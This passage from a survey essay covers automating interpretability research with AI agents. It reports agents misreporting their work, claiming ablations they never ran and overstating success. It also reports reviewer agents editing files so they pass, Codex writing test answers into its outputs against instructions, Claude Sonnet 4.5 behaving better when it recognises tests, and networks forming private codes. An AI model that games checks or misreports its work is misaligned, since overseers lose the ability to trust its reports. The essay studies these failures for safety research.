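The simpler one-pass system, which did about as well, had Claude write its descriptions from results for only ten prompts, including patches from randomly chosen sentences. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a similar result for SAE features, where an agent scored only as well as a one-pass method and human experts scored below both. That is as much a reason to doubt the score as to doubt the agent. Matching descriptions to published groups is also an easy test when a circuit has few groups. One of the six circuits has only two, so a judge picking at random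 would be right half the time.

Human answers aren't always a reliable standard. The doubtful "previous-token head" label in Pythia-160M came from one of these published analyses. In the box-tracking circuit, both AI systems found several heads that didn't consistently behave as the original paper described. An agent that reports such a discrepancy scores lower than one that repeats the literature.

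Comparing final answers also leaves out how the agent reached them. For the Mary-and-John task, the agent wrote new sentences to test its hypotheses. One was about a company sending a proposal to a client, which the agent used to check whether a head worked only with people's names. The one-pass system couldn't run tests like this, but the scores don't reflect this difference.

The agent may also have remembered the answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the parts with their layer and head numbers. This knowledge mostly didn't show in its research reports, where Claude never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the original paper's terms, and made mistakes. On the box-tracking task, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

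To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers corrupted their experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

If Claude were only reciting from memory, the noise wouldn't affect its accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply once the noise level α passed 0.7, so both systems were using the evidence. It barely fell at lower levels, but the test doesn't show whether Claude could still see the pattern through the noise or was filling the gaps from memory.

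### Swapping heads

The same study proposes a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. The test swaps each set separately and measures how far the model's predictions move:

distance = ½ × (change from swapping "where" + change from swapping "what").

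Each head then gets a score of

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative if a head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages for five of the six circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Human experts | Agent | One-pass system |
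|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping but fell well short of the experts on most circuits. Results varied a lot between runs, and the best grouping of the acronym heads scored 0.30, higher than the experts' grouping. A team could therefore run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping.

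The swap test scores only the agent's groups, not its descriptions of them. An agent that grouped the right heads but wrongly called them "punctuation heads" would score no lower. An agent that remembered the groups would also score as well as one that discovered them. So far the test covers only attention heads, and in Pythia-160M its scores had almost no relation to agreement with the published groups. Swapping weights may also push a model into states that never occur in normal use, as other interventions can.

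### Circuits with a known answer

Another way around the memory problem is to build models whose workings nobody has published. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow the steps of known programs. One computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Because the programs specify what each of the 163 components should do, the researchers could grade an agent without relying on another team's interpretation.

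Their agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the correct role out of five for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it correctly worked out what the whole circuit does in 83% of cases. The written descriptions of components were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

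Most failures came after the agent had formed a hypothesis. In a sample that people graded, hypotheses from the three closed models almost always followed from their observations. But Claude's plans for testing its hypotheses averaged only 1.24 out of 2 for soundness. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, but its code ran without error only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude's.

Grading only the final answer can hide how an agent reached it. On 31 of the circuits, the general-purpose agent Claude Code identified the overall task as often as the specialised agent did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the model it was studying in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

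Skipping interventions can lead an agent to wrong conclusions about a real model. Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Claude described eight correctly. Gemini described one correctly and got seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

### Checking the code as well as the report

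Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablations that were missing from their code, and agents that presented a correlation as a causal test. One agent "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component appeared in a list of components, without running the model.

Tan's team built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to review the first. It checks three things:

- Coherence: does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusion?
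- Reproducibility: can another agent rerun the work and get the same results?
- Generalizability: does the finding hold for a new model, new data or a related task?

In the talk, Tan admitted that nobody knew how to evaluate such an evaluator. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt in *The Story is Not the Science*, comparing MechEvalAgent with human experts on 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten studying open-ended questions, and people had written the other ten. One expert reviewed each project, using the same checklist as MechEvalAgent.

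More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The human-written projects had problems too, including missing code and a notebook file that wouldn't open. The failure rates are high partly because a project had to pass each check in all three of MechEvalAgent's runs. If a sound project has a 95% chance of passing a check in one run, it has an 86% chance of passing it in all three, assuming the runs are independent.

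MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more. If all 51 are real, it found 118 of 138 known failures (86%), while the experts found 87 (63%). The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the 51 are real, but all three experts co-wrote the paper.

Some of the failures would have misled readers. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported the published explanation of the Mary-and-John task, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. A third calculated its main result on the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported a correlation of 0.66, while the full dataset gave 0.72. This understated the result, so an evaluator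 that looked only for exaggeration would have missed the mistake.

When the evaluator could not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, whether it could read the code or only the report. Running the code also corrected a mistake by an expert, who had criticised an agent for switching to a different model without justification. The agent had switched only after the first model failed to load.

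In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, against its instructions. Stricter prompts mostly stopped this, and the team added file restrictions and version control to catch further changes. MechEvalAgent also missed 20 problems that people found. In one, an agent had presented a neuron's effect on translation as its average effect across several tasks.

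### Too much for people to read

The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes on agents' projects and about an hour on human-written ones. Goodfire had already named human verification as the main bottleneck when it described its own research agents in 2025. Its agents were over-optimistic. For example, they would highlight the one input in a hundred that worked, or accept a perfect score that was caused by a bug. A second "critic" agent caught some of these errors. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

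Other teams have the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a system, ScientistTwo, that wrote 86 papers. Human reviewers read only 33 of them. If each review took 2.2 hours, reviewing 10,000 agent-run studies would take 22,000 hours, or more than 11 years of one person's full-time work.

AI judges could do more of the reviewing, but they may be less discerning. *Mechanist* compares three agent systems on claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received only a claim and had to design an experiment to test it. Three human experts and two AI models scored the work. All five ranked the Mechanist system first, but the experts' scores differed more between systems, perhaps because the experts noticed subtler mistakes in method. The experts gave Mechanist 90.3% on multimodal models and 67.4% on safety.

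People could also review a random sample. If a reviewer checks n studies and finds nothing wrong, the error rate among all the studies is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / (n × c),

where c is the share of errors that the reviewer recognises. For a perfect reviewer and 100 studies, the limit is 3%. For one who catches 63% of errors, like the experts above, it is 4.8%. But if the errors are of a kind that reviewers catch only 5% of the time, the limit rises to 60%, and the clean sample means very little.

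### When a reviewer can't recognise the error

Some errors may be of this last kind. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety research without trying to deceive anyone. In the scenario they consider, each generation of AI helps people check the next, as in Leike's plan. It does this by estimating the probability that the new model is secretly pursuing goals of its own, and the developer deploys the model if the estimate looks low enough.

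One hard-to-supervise task in producing that estimate is deciding what a measurement means. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations). Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the model's behaviour once it has real power.

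Another is adding up evidence that shares a weakness. Suppose ten interpretability studies find no sign of deception, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If the chances are independent, all ten miss it with probability

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose that all ten use the same SAE, and there is a 5% chance that it has no feature for the kind of deception in question. The probability that all ten miss the deception is then at least 5%, or about 500,000 times higher. The overall assessment could be badly wrong even if every study were correct about what it measured.

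People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an agent's mistakes would be harder to catch. Training an agent to win human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of the same model share blind spots, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually an agent may make arguments that no person can follow.

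Training on human approval can't correct errors that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. Or they could split a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it. Some of the smaller judgements would still be hard, and existing methods for combining them don't handle evidence with shared weaknesses.

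### Which interpretability findings are hard to supervise

Much of interpretability isn't like this. The difficulty depends on what an agent claims.

| An agent's claim | How to check it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "I ablated head 10.7" | Read the code and rerun it | Almost nothing |
| "Head 10.7 suppresses repeated words" | Predict its effect on new text, then ablate it | Which text to use |
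| "These 12 heads are the whole circuit" | Ablate everything else and look for counterexamples | When to stop looking |
| "This probe detects lying" | Try it on models that researchers trained to lie | Whether other lies look the same inside |
| "This model has no hidden goals" | Combine the evidence from many studies | What the evidence means, and which weaknesses it shares |

Rerunning code and testing predictions work well for checking the first two claims. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues more broadly that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The first guess about head 10.7 was wrong but testable, and it harmed nobody in the year before another team corrected it. If a powerful model were mistakenly declared safe, there might be less than a year to correct the mistake before the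 model caused harm.

Simple checks also catch a lot. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the claims passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed when the system forced the agent through verification steps. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), reviewers found invented references, or results or settings that didn't match the code and logs, in roughly a third of Claude Code's papers but fewer than a tenth of those by OpenAI's Codex. *Beyond the Text* (2026) notes that agents can produce such mismatches without intending to fabricate anything, because they keep revising the code and the paper separately. Human researchers' papers have mismatches too. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reran released code and found a paper that stated a setting its code didn't use.

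But a study can pass all these checks and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) explains that a successful check certifies only what the software checked, which may differ from what the author claimed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), for example, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers were unpublished, so neither agent could have remembered the answer. Researchers who had written the papers graded the results. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differs from a model's usual data. It tried a few signals from the model's internals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called a huge leap.

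Both papers got clear rejections, although the agents supplied code to reproduce every result and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. AI reviewers had already raised many of the human experts' objections, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. The experiment doesn't show how reliable the AI reviewers are, because they might have rejected good papers too. It was also small, because this kind of grading takes an expert days.

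Readers may trust agents' findings less. In a LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter expected people to know that AI-generated research contains errors and to discount all of it. Millions of good-looking papers might then shift opinion only as much as thousands of human ones would. On this view, unreliable agents would mainly waste work, and false confidence is a smaller danger. A commenter who tests safety-critical machines added that engineers can measure part of what Bowkis and colleagues leave to judgement, such as whether the tests covered the situations that matter, but conceded that this doesn't help with adding up evidence that shares a weakness, or with deciding whether a probe measures anything relevant to safety.

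## Can interpretability progress be made into a training target?

AI improves fastest at work where software can measure progress, such as speeding up training code or raising scores on the alignment benchmarks that Chen and colleagues gave their agents. An agent can hill-climb on such work, meaning it repeatedly changes a method and keeps the changes that raise a score.

Most interpretability scores measure the quality of one explanation at a time. An agent that raises them may get better at labelling features without testing whether features are the right thing to label. A score for whole methods would be much more useful. Agents could then invent methods by trial and error, and extra computing would produce progress on the work that Africa expects people to keep doing longest.

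### A reward for useful methods

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, sets out a detailed proposal for such a score. It assumes AI that can do a well-defined month of work about as well as a research scientist at a leading lab. The idea is to judge an interpretability method by how much it helps another agent to predict what a model will do:

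1. A research agent receives some practice tasks and writes a method, in code, for analysing a model's internals.
2. Software runs the method on the model once and saves the result, which might be a set of circuits or the weights of an SAE. The computing for this step is free.
3. A second agent, which doesn't learn, attempts tasks that the research agent has never seen, once with the saved analysis and once without it.
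4. The research agent earns a reward for any gain in accuracy and any saving in computing. Training adjusts it to earn more, and the cycle repeats.

In plain notation,

reward = average over tasks of [(a₁ − a₀) + w × (c₀ − c₁)].

Here a₀ and c₀ are the second agent's accuracy and compute use without the analysis, a₁ and c₁ are its accuracy and compute use with the analysis, and w is the value of saving one unit of compute. Suppose two tasks both consist of yes-or-no questions, and w is 0.01 per GPU-hour.

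| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 60% in 50 hours | 80% in 20 hours | – |
| A useful method | 70% in 30 hours | 78% in 25 hours | 0.115 |
| Guessing at random | 50% in 0 hours | 50% in 0 hours | 0.15 |

The useful method earns 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 on the first task and −0.02 − 0.05 = −0.07 on the second. Guessing earns more because it saves so much computing. With w at 0.002, the useful method earns 0.055 and guessing earns −0.13. The post acknowledges this kind of problem, saying that the reward may work only if someone sets the computing term precisely and that finding the right setting by experiment could cost too much.

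The argument that this would automate the field rests on three subclaims:

- Successful new methods would solve such tasks more efficiently than studying the model's behaviour alone.
- People can assemble enough suitable tasks without first making progress in interpretability.
- Given those tasks, agents can discover better methods by optimising the reward, and spending more computing will bring predictable progress.

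A suitable task has answers that are hard to predict from a model's behaviour but easy to verify. One example is predicting which of 1,000 texts would improve a model most if developers trained it on that text. Researchers have to try all 1,000 to find the true answer, but only once, and can then check any number of predictions with almost no extra work. The tasks needn't concern safety, and about 25 should be enough, according to the post. The post excludes tasks that an AI judge has to grade, since the research agent would learn the judge's biases instead of the model's workings.

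The first subclaim looks weakest on current evidence. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment was similar to one round of scoring under this reward, and the tools they tested for examining model internals would have scored roughly zero, even before the penalty for compute. Pando's automated search started from a tool that did help, but improved on it only slightly. A research agent can't improve much if almost everything it tries scores zero.

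The post's alternative is a score based on compression, which develops a programme of the Alignment Research Center. A good explanation should be short and leave little about the model's behaviour unexplained, so the score to minimise is

total bits = length of the explanation + surprise that remains.

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, half of them yes. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. If a 200-bit explanation predicts 95% of them, recording which predictions are wrong takes about 286 more bits, for a total of 486. A 600-bit explanation that predicts 99% needs only about 81 more bits but totals 681, so the shorter explanation scores better. Scoring explanations by this total would put circuits, SAEs and methods that nobody has thought of on one scale, perhaps with a single task. But researchers first need a fair way to measure the length of any kind of explanation. According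 to the post, this route is less likely to succeed because it may need a theoretical breakthrough.

### What the search might find

The post also gives credences for what agents would find if the search produced methods far better than any people have developed. Each figure is roughly the probability that progress would then stall at that level for a year.

| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| Full decompilation of the network, in concepts that match people's own | 5% |
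| A substantial but partial decomposition into circuits, features or something more general | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools that give no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that work only on inputs and outputs beat interpretability on every reward | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

These guesses come from one post, but they are informative because the post is optimistic about automation. The strong conclusion, that AI will fully explain models before it is broadly superhuman, probably requires the first outcome, which the post gives only a 5% chance even if the search succeeds. The second outcome would still be a large advance. The post's example is a decomposition that leaves about a factor of ten in compute unexplained, whereas Bushnaq estimated that some of the best SAEs of 2024 usually lost at least that much at a single layer.

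In the third and fourth outcomes, with a combined credence of 40%, the reward would rise and people would learn very little about how models work. A commenter from the research group Timaeus pointed out that the reward does not require the saved analysis to be readable. According to the reply, the result might indeed not be interpretability in the current sense, but the method would still have to work from the model's weights, and a fixed AI model would still have to be able to use the result without special training. An AI could then inspect other AIs more efficiently, but people would have to trust its account of what it found.

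Even a good decomposition would suit some safety problems better than others. For example, it could help with sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Training tasks that involve estimating how well a model could perform under the best prompt would reward methods for finding the structures behind its abilities, and those structures should help distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability.

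Detecting long-term scheming is harder. Suppose a model pursues a goal over several weeks, while the longest input in training covers an hour's work. No training task gave the research agent a reason to capture such long-term goals, so the saved analysis may not show them. Developers could instead reward a method directly for finding inputs that make a model misbehave. They would need an AI judge to recognise misbehaviour, and with enough optimisation the method would find inputs that fool the judge.

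### An agent that raised an interpretability score

*Agentic-imodels*, published in May 2026, is an example of hill-climbing on an interpretability score, but in an easier setting than language models. The models it scores predict one column of a table from the others, and a description of the whole model fits on a page. A language model's internals are far too large for that.

Each candidate is a piece of code that fits itself to a table and prints a description of the result. It gets one score for the accuracy of its predictions on 65 datasets and another for how well GPT-4o can answer questions about it from the description alone. For example, a simple linear model might print

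y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

One question for GPT-4o is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The correct answer is 5.97. Other questions are which input matters most, or what value of an input would produce a given prediction.

Claude Code or Codex edited the code, ran both evaluations, recorded the scores and tried another idea, typically for 50 to 200 rounds. Nine runs produced 467 working models. Among existing models, TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, predicted best, but GPT-4o passed only 17% of the tests on it. An evolved model called HingeEBM predicted almost as well, and GPT-4o passed 71% of the tests on it.

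Those percentages come from 157 tests that the coding agents never saw. The agents had optimised for a separate set of 43 tests, and some agents cheated. The worst case was Codex at its highest effort setting, which wrote the answers to the 43 tests into its models' descriptions, although its instructions forbade this. The unseen tests revealed the cheating, and among the other models the two sets of scores agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.65).

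The evolved models also helped agents with real data analysis. On a benchmark of 13 datasets, GPT-4o compared each agent's analysis with one by human experts.

| Data-analysis agent | Gain from the evolved models |
|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 7.9% |

Pointing Copilot or Codex to existing packages of interpretable models changed their scores by less than 4%, so the prompt alone doesn't explain these gains. The agent with the least room to improve gained the least. GPT-4o graded both the optimisation and the final benchmark, which may have contributed to the gains, but the interpretability scores changed little when other models graded them.

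A subtler weakness is that eight of the ten best models optimise what they print separately from how they predict. HingeEBM, for example, prints a simple linear equation but predicts with a more complicated one. Such a summary can be very useful, but it could mislead an auditor who needs to know exactly what a model will do.

### When the score rises and the explanations get worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Labels for SAE features are an example. A detection score doesn't penalise a label that fits many features equally well, so an agent can score well with vague phrases. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined labels written by human experts and found a collision rate of 82.1%, where a collision means that one explanation describes several features. It predicts that automated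 labels will be at least as bad.

The clearest evidence from language models concerns Anthropic's activation-to-text tool, because developers train it directly on an interpretability score. With h as the original activation and ĥ as the second network's reconstruction from the description, the reward is

−‖h − ĥ‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected this training to reduce false claims, since removing a true claim hurts the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but it did not reduce them. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models. Unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In the four versions that Anthropic released, the text the model was reading did not support 76% to 93% of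 the claims. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three other names.

A false claim can help the second network because even an invented name indicates that the text is about somebody's name. The two networks can also develop a private code. If the first always wrote "Tuesday" when a model was about to refuse a request, the second would learn the association, and the reward would be as high as for an accurate description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that networks trained together this way consistently developed such codes in an artificial setting where the truth was known.

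Some true information earns no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. An explanation that calls it horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the second network's best single guess is no better than before. Lek and colleagues designed a reward that accounts for the whole range of possible activations. It limited the growth in false claims and kept much of the gain in usefulness.

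That gain was real, since a measure of how well an explanation distinguishes a text from a similar one roughly doubled under the original reward. But more training can also eventually make explanations less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found this with Qwen3-8B. Scores on all the paper's tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, the reward kept rising, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a passage was written. Training may have replaced these details with others that help reconstruction more.

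Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding claims that an AI judge could verify. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made explanations more accurate, but using it for longer made them vague and hedged, presumably because vague claims are hard to prove false.

### Better sparse autoencoders, at least on paper

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, March 2026) describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs overnight. The test data were synthetic, with 16,384 known features, so software could check whether an SAE detected the right ones. The F1 score, which is high only if the SAE misses few features and detects few that are absent, rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning. Within another day it reached 0.97, matching classifiers that had learned from the correct answers.

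Claude's most original contribution was to turn an algorithm from a 2010 paper, which Chanin had never heard of, into a new kind of SAE. This comes close to inventing a method, and Claude needed little more than a clear score and 20-minute experiments to do it. Many of the other improvements came from Chanin's suggestions or existing code. Claude also once declared an idea a failure when a bug had stopped the code from testing it.

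The gains may not carry over to real language models. In those models, the new SAE seemed to break with the setting that had worked best, and with gentler settings Chanin couldn't separate improvement from noise. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000. In the comments, a researcher who had automated a similar search at Google DeepMind suspected that many reported gains of this kind are noise, because agents can try so many ideas. If 100 changes have no effect and random error in the score has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of them will look like an improvement of about 0.025. Retesting the winner on fresh data would reveal this, as long as nobody used that data to choose it.

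Two months later, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard benchmark for SAEs on real models. Two of its measures got worse as an SAE trained, so an agent optimising them could score well by barely training it. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished similar SAEs, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE reconstructs activations. An agent looking for a reliable measure would therefore choose reconstruction.

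### Google DeepMind's case for practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team regrets having relied on that signal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it describes spending much of 2024 on SAEs and judging them by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity (how few features they use at a time). The error fell, but nobody knew what a lower error meant, or how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. A later finding supports this complaint. *SynthSAEBench*, the paper behind Chanin's synthetic data, found a type of SAE that improves reconstruction without learning the true features. Yet *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026) still set agents the goal of improving reconstruction and sparsity together. As safeguards, it required improvements to preserve the language model's behaviour and hold in two model families.

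DeepMind's team recommends "proxy tasks", which give objective feedback and track progress towards a real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to that goal. The team learned more from such tasks than from reconstruction. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

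*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda emphasises that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods, including sparse autoencoders, and having a practical task made it possible to compare them.

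DeepMind has also used AI to optimize probes that read Gemini's activations and detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). It used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and keeps the better versions. AlphaEvolve started from a standard probe design and searched for changes that reduced a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks. On separate test data, error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, about the same as the best human-designed probe.

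| Attacks missed | Starting design | AlphaEvolve's design |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |

The overall score improved even though the new probe missed more jailbreaks. Neither kind of attack was in the training data, so only the wider test could reveal the trade-off. The probe is useful, but it doesn't explain how Gemini works.

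DeepMind's team warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too. A lie detector that catches only models that explicitly plan to lie could score well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without serving the goal, and change the task when they find one. This is harder when an agent can try hundreds of methods before anyone looks at the results.

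Critics think that practical scores will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when interpretability has to beat black-box methods on a metric, the work that survives is whatever beat them, whether or not it explained anything. The objection applies directly to the reward in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, because that reward subtracts what an agent can achieve without the analysis. The discovery of copy suppression would probably have earned little reward, since anyone can easily find out what GPT-2 predicts by running it.

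A commenter on DeepMind's post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries around their eventual uses. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected work sometimes finds what focused work misses, and wants part of the field to keep doing it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which DeepMind considers unusually successful at exploratory research, uses objective tasks mainly to validate a finding at the end and gets little help from them before that. If agents work the same way, a practical score will help them reject bad methods, but they will need another way to choose which ideas to try.

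## Which other fields might be automated sooner?

Interpretability has no trusted score for whole methods, which makes it harder to automate than any field that has one. How much harder depends on what makes a field easy to automate, and researchers have proposed several criteria.

### What makes a field easy to automate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear measurement has improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, they can only think about a claim and argue over it. Carlsmith worries most about evaluating conceptual research, because people have a poor record of agreeing on it.

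The difficulty of the ideas doesn't affect the classification. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but others could check the mathematics and test the predictions, so it isn't conceptual research in this sense. Carlsmith counts tracing a model's circuits as normal science. Interpretability also includes number-go-up work, such as lowering an SAE's reconstruction error, and mostly conceptual work, such as deciding what would count as a full explanation of a model.

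Africa lists five properties that speed up automation: results that are easy to check, a well-specified task, fast feedback, plenty of training data and few domains to combine. A lack of training data may hold interpretability back, because the field is young and has far fewer worked examples than mathematics or programming.

### Evaluations and red teaming

According to a January 2026 forecast, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research thinks evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) are easier to automate than "insight-heavy interpretability". Hobbhahn's post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), only partly supports this and gives no overall ranking.

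Hobbhahn describes red teaming as a narrow, structured task with a clear objective. He also thinks specialised AI could build evaluations at least one model generation before it could do AI research in general, because building evaluations looks narrower. Monitoring, or watching a model's actions for signs of harm, could also benefit early from automation, because many improvements need only small changes to prompts or training data.

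Interpretability appears at both ends of Hobbhahn's scale. Labelling features, assembling circuits by a recipe and checking labels are repetitive once someone has settled the conceptual question. Hobbhahn then describes three levels of research:

- Trying variations of a method, such as SAEs with different activation functions, which AI could take over soon.
- Improving part of a method, such as the labelling step, and comparing the result rigorously with the original.
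- Inventing a new paradigm, which Hobbhahn expects to be much harder to automate than a typical capabilities project.

Inventing a new interpretability paradigm is hard partly because, after about five years of trying, researchers still had no clear way to evaluate an entirely new approach. Deciding which dangers evaluations should test for is also hard, and Hobbhahn expects AI to help with that later than with the technical work. The fairest reading is that AI will automate the building of evaluations before the invention of interpretability paradigms. The post gives no reason to expect AI to automate feature labelling later than either evaluations or red teaming.

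### Two rankings of safety research

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026) ranks ten fields by how soon AI could run the whole research process with little or no human involvement. It scores each field out of five on how easily people can verify results and on how much leading AI companies would gain from automating it.

| Field, in ranked order | Feedback quality | Economic incentive |
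|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't fully check) | 3 | 5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be hostile) | 3 | 4 |
| Model organisms (models trained to have a known flaw) | 4 | 2 |
| Emergent misalignment (narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour) | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 4 |
| Technical governance | 3 | 2 |
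| Field building | 1 | 2 |
| Theoretical alignment | 1 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 1 | 1 |

Scalable oversight ranks above interpretability despite a lower total score, eight to interpretability's nine. The author originally put interpretability first, then changed the order because automating the other fields safely depends on scalable oversight. This reasoning is circular, as the author admits, because automating oversight research also requires good oversight.

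Interpretability gets the maximum score for feedback, mainly because researchers can steer a model and look at what it writes. That score overstates how easy it is to check findings, because steering can show that a feature affects the output but not that an explanation of the feature is right or complete. The author expects new methods to need some human insight, and calls the whole ranking a rough, hand-wavy educated guess.

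The forecast that cites Hobbhahn predicts the order in which AI will make research areas ten times faster, a speedup that may not require full automation. It rates five areas each of safety and capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven weighted factors. On every factor, a higher rating means the area is easier to speed up.

| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Alignment theory | Scalable oversight | AI control | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
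|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 2.12 | 4.00 | 6.25 | 7.62 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 6.06 | 7.56 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 4.12 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.88 | 1.38 | 3.88 | 4.38 | 3.62 |
| Limited by labour, not computing | 2.5 | 7.88 | 10.00 | 6.75 | 8.12 | 7.62 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
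| Company incentive | 0.5 | 3.88 | 1.88 | 4.00 | 4.62 | 5.38 |
| Weighted average | | 5.53 | 4.04 | 4.76 | 5.78 | 5.93 |

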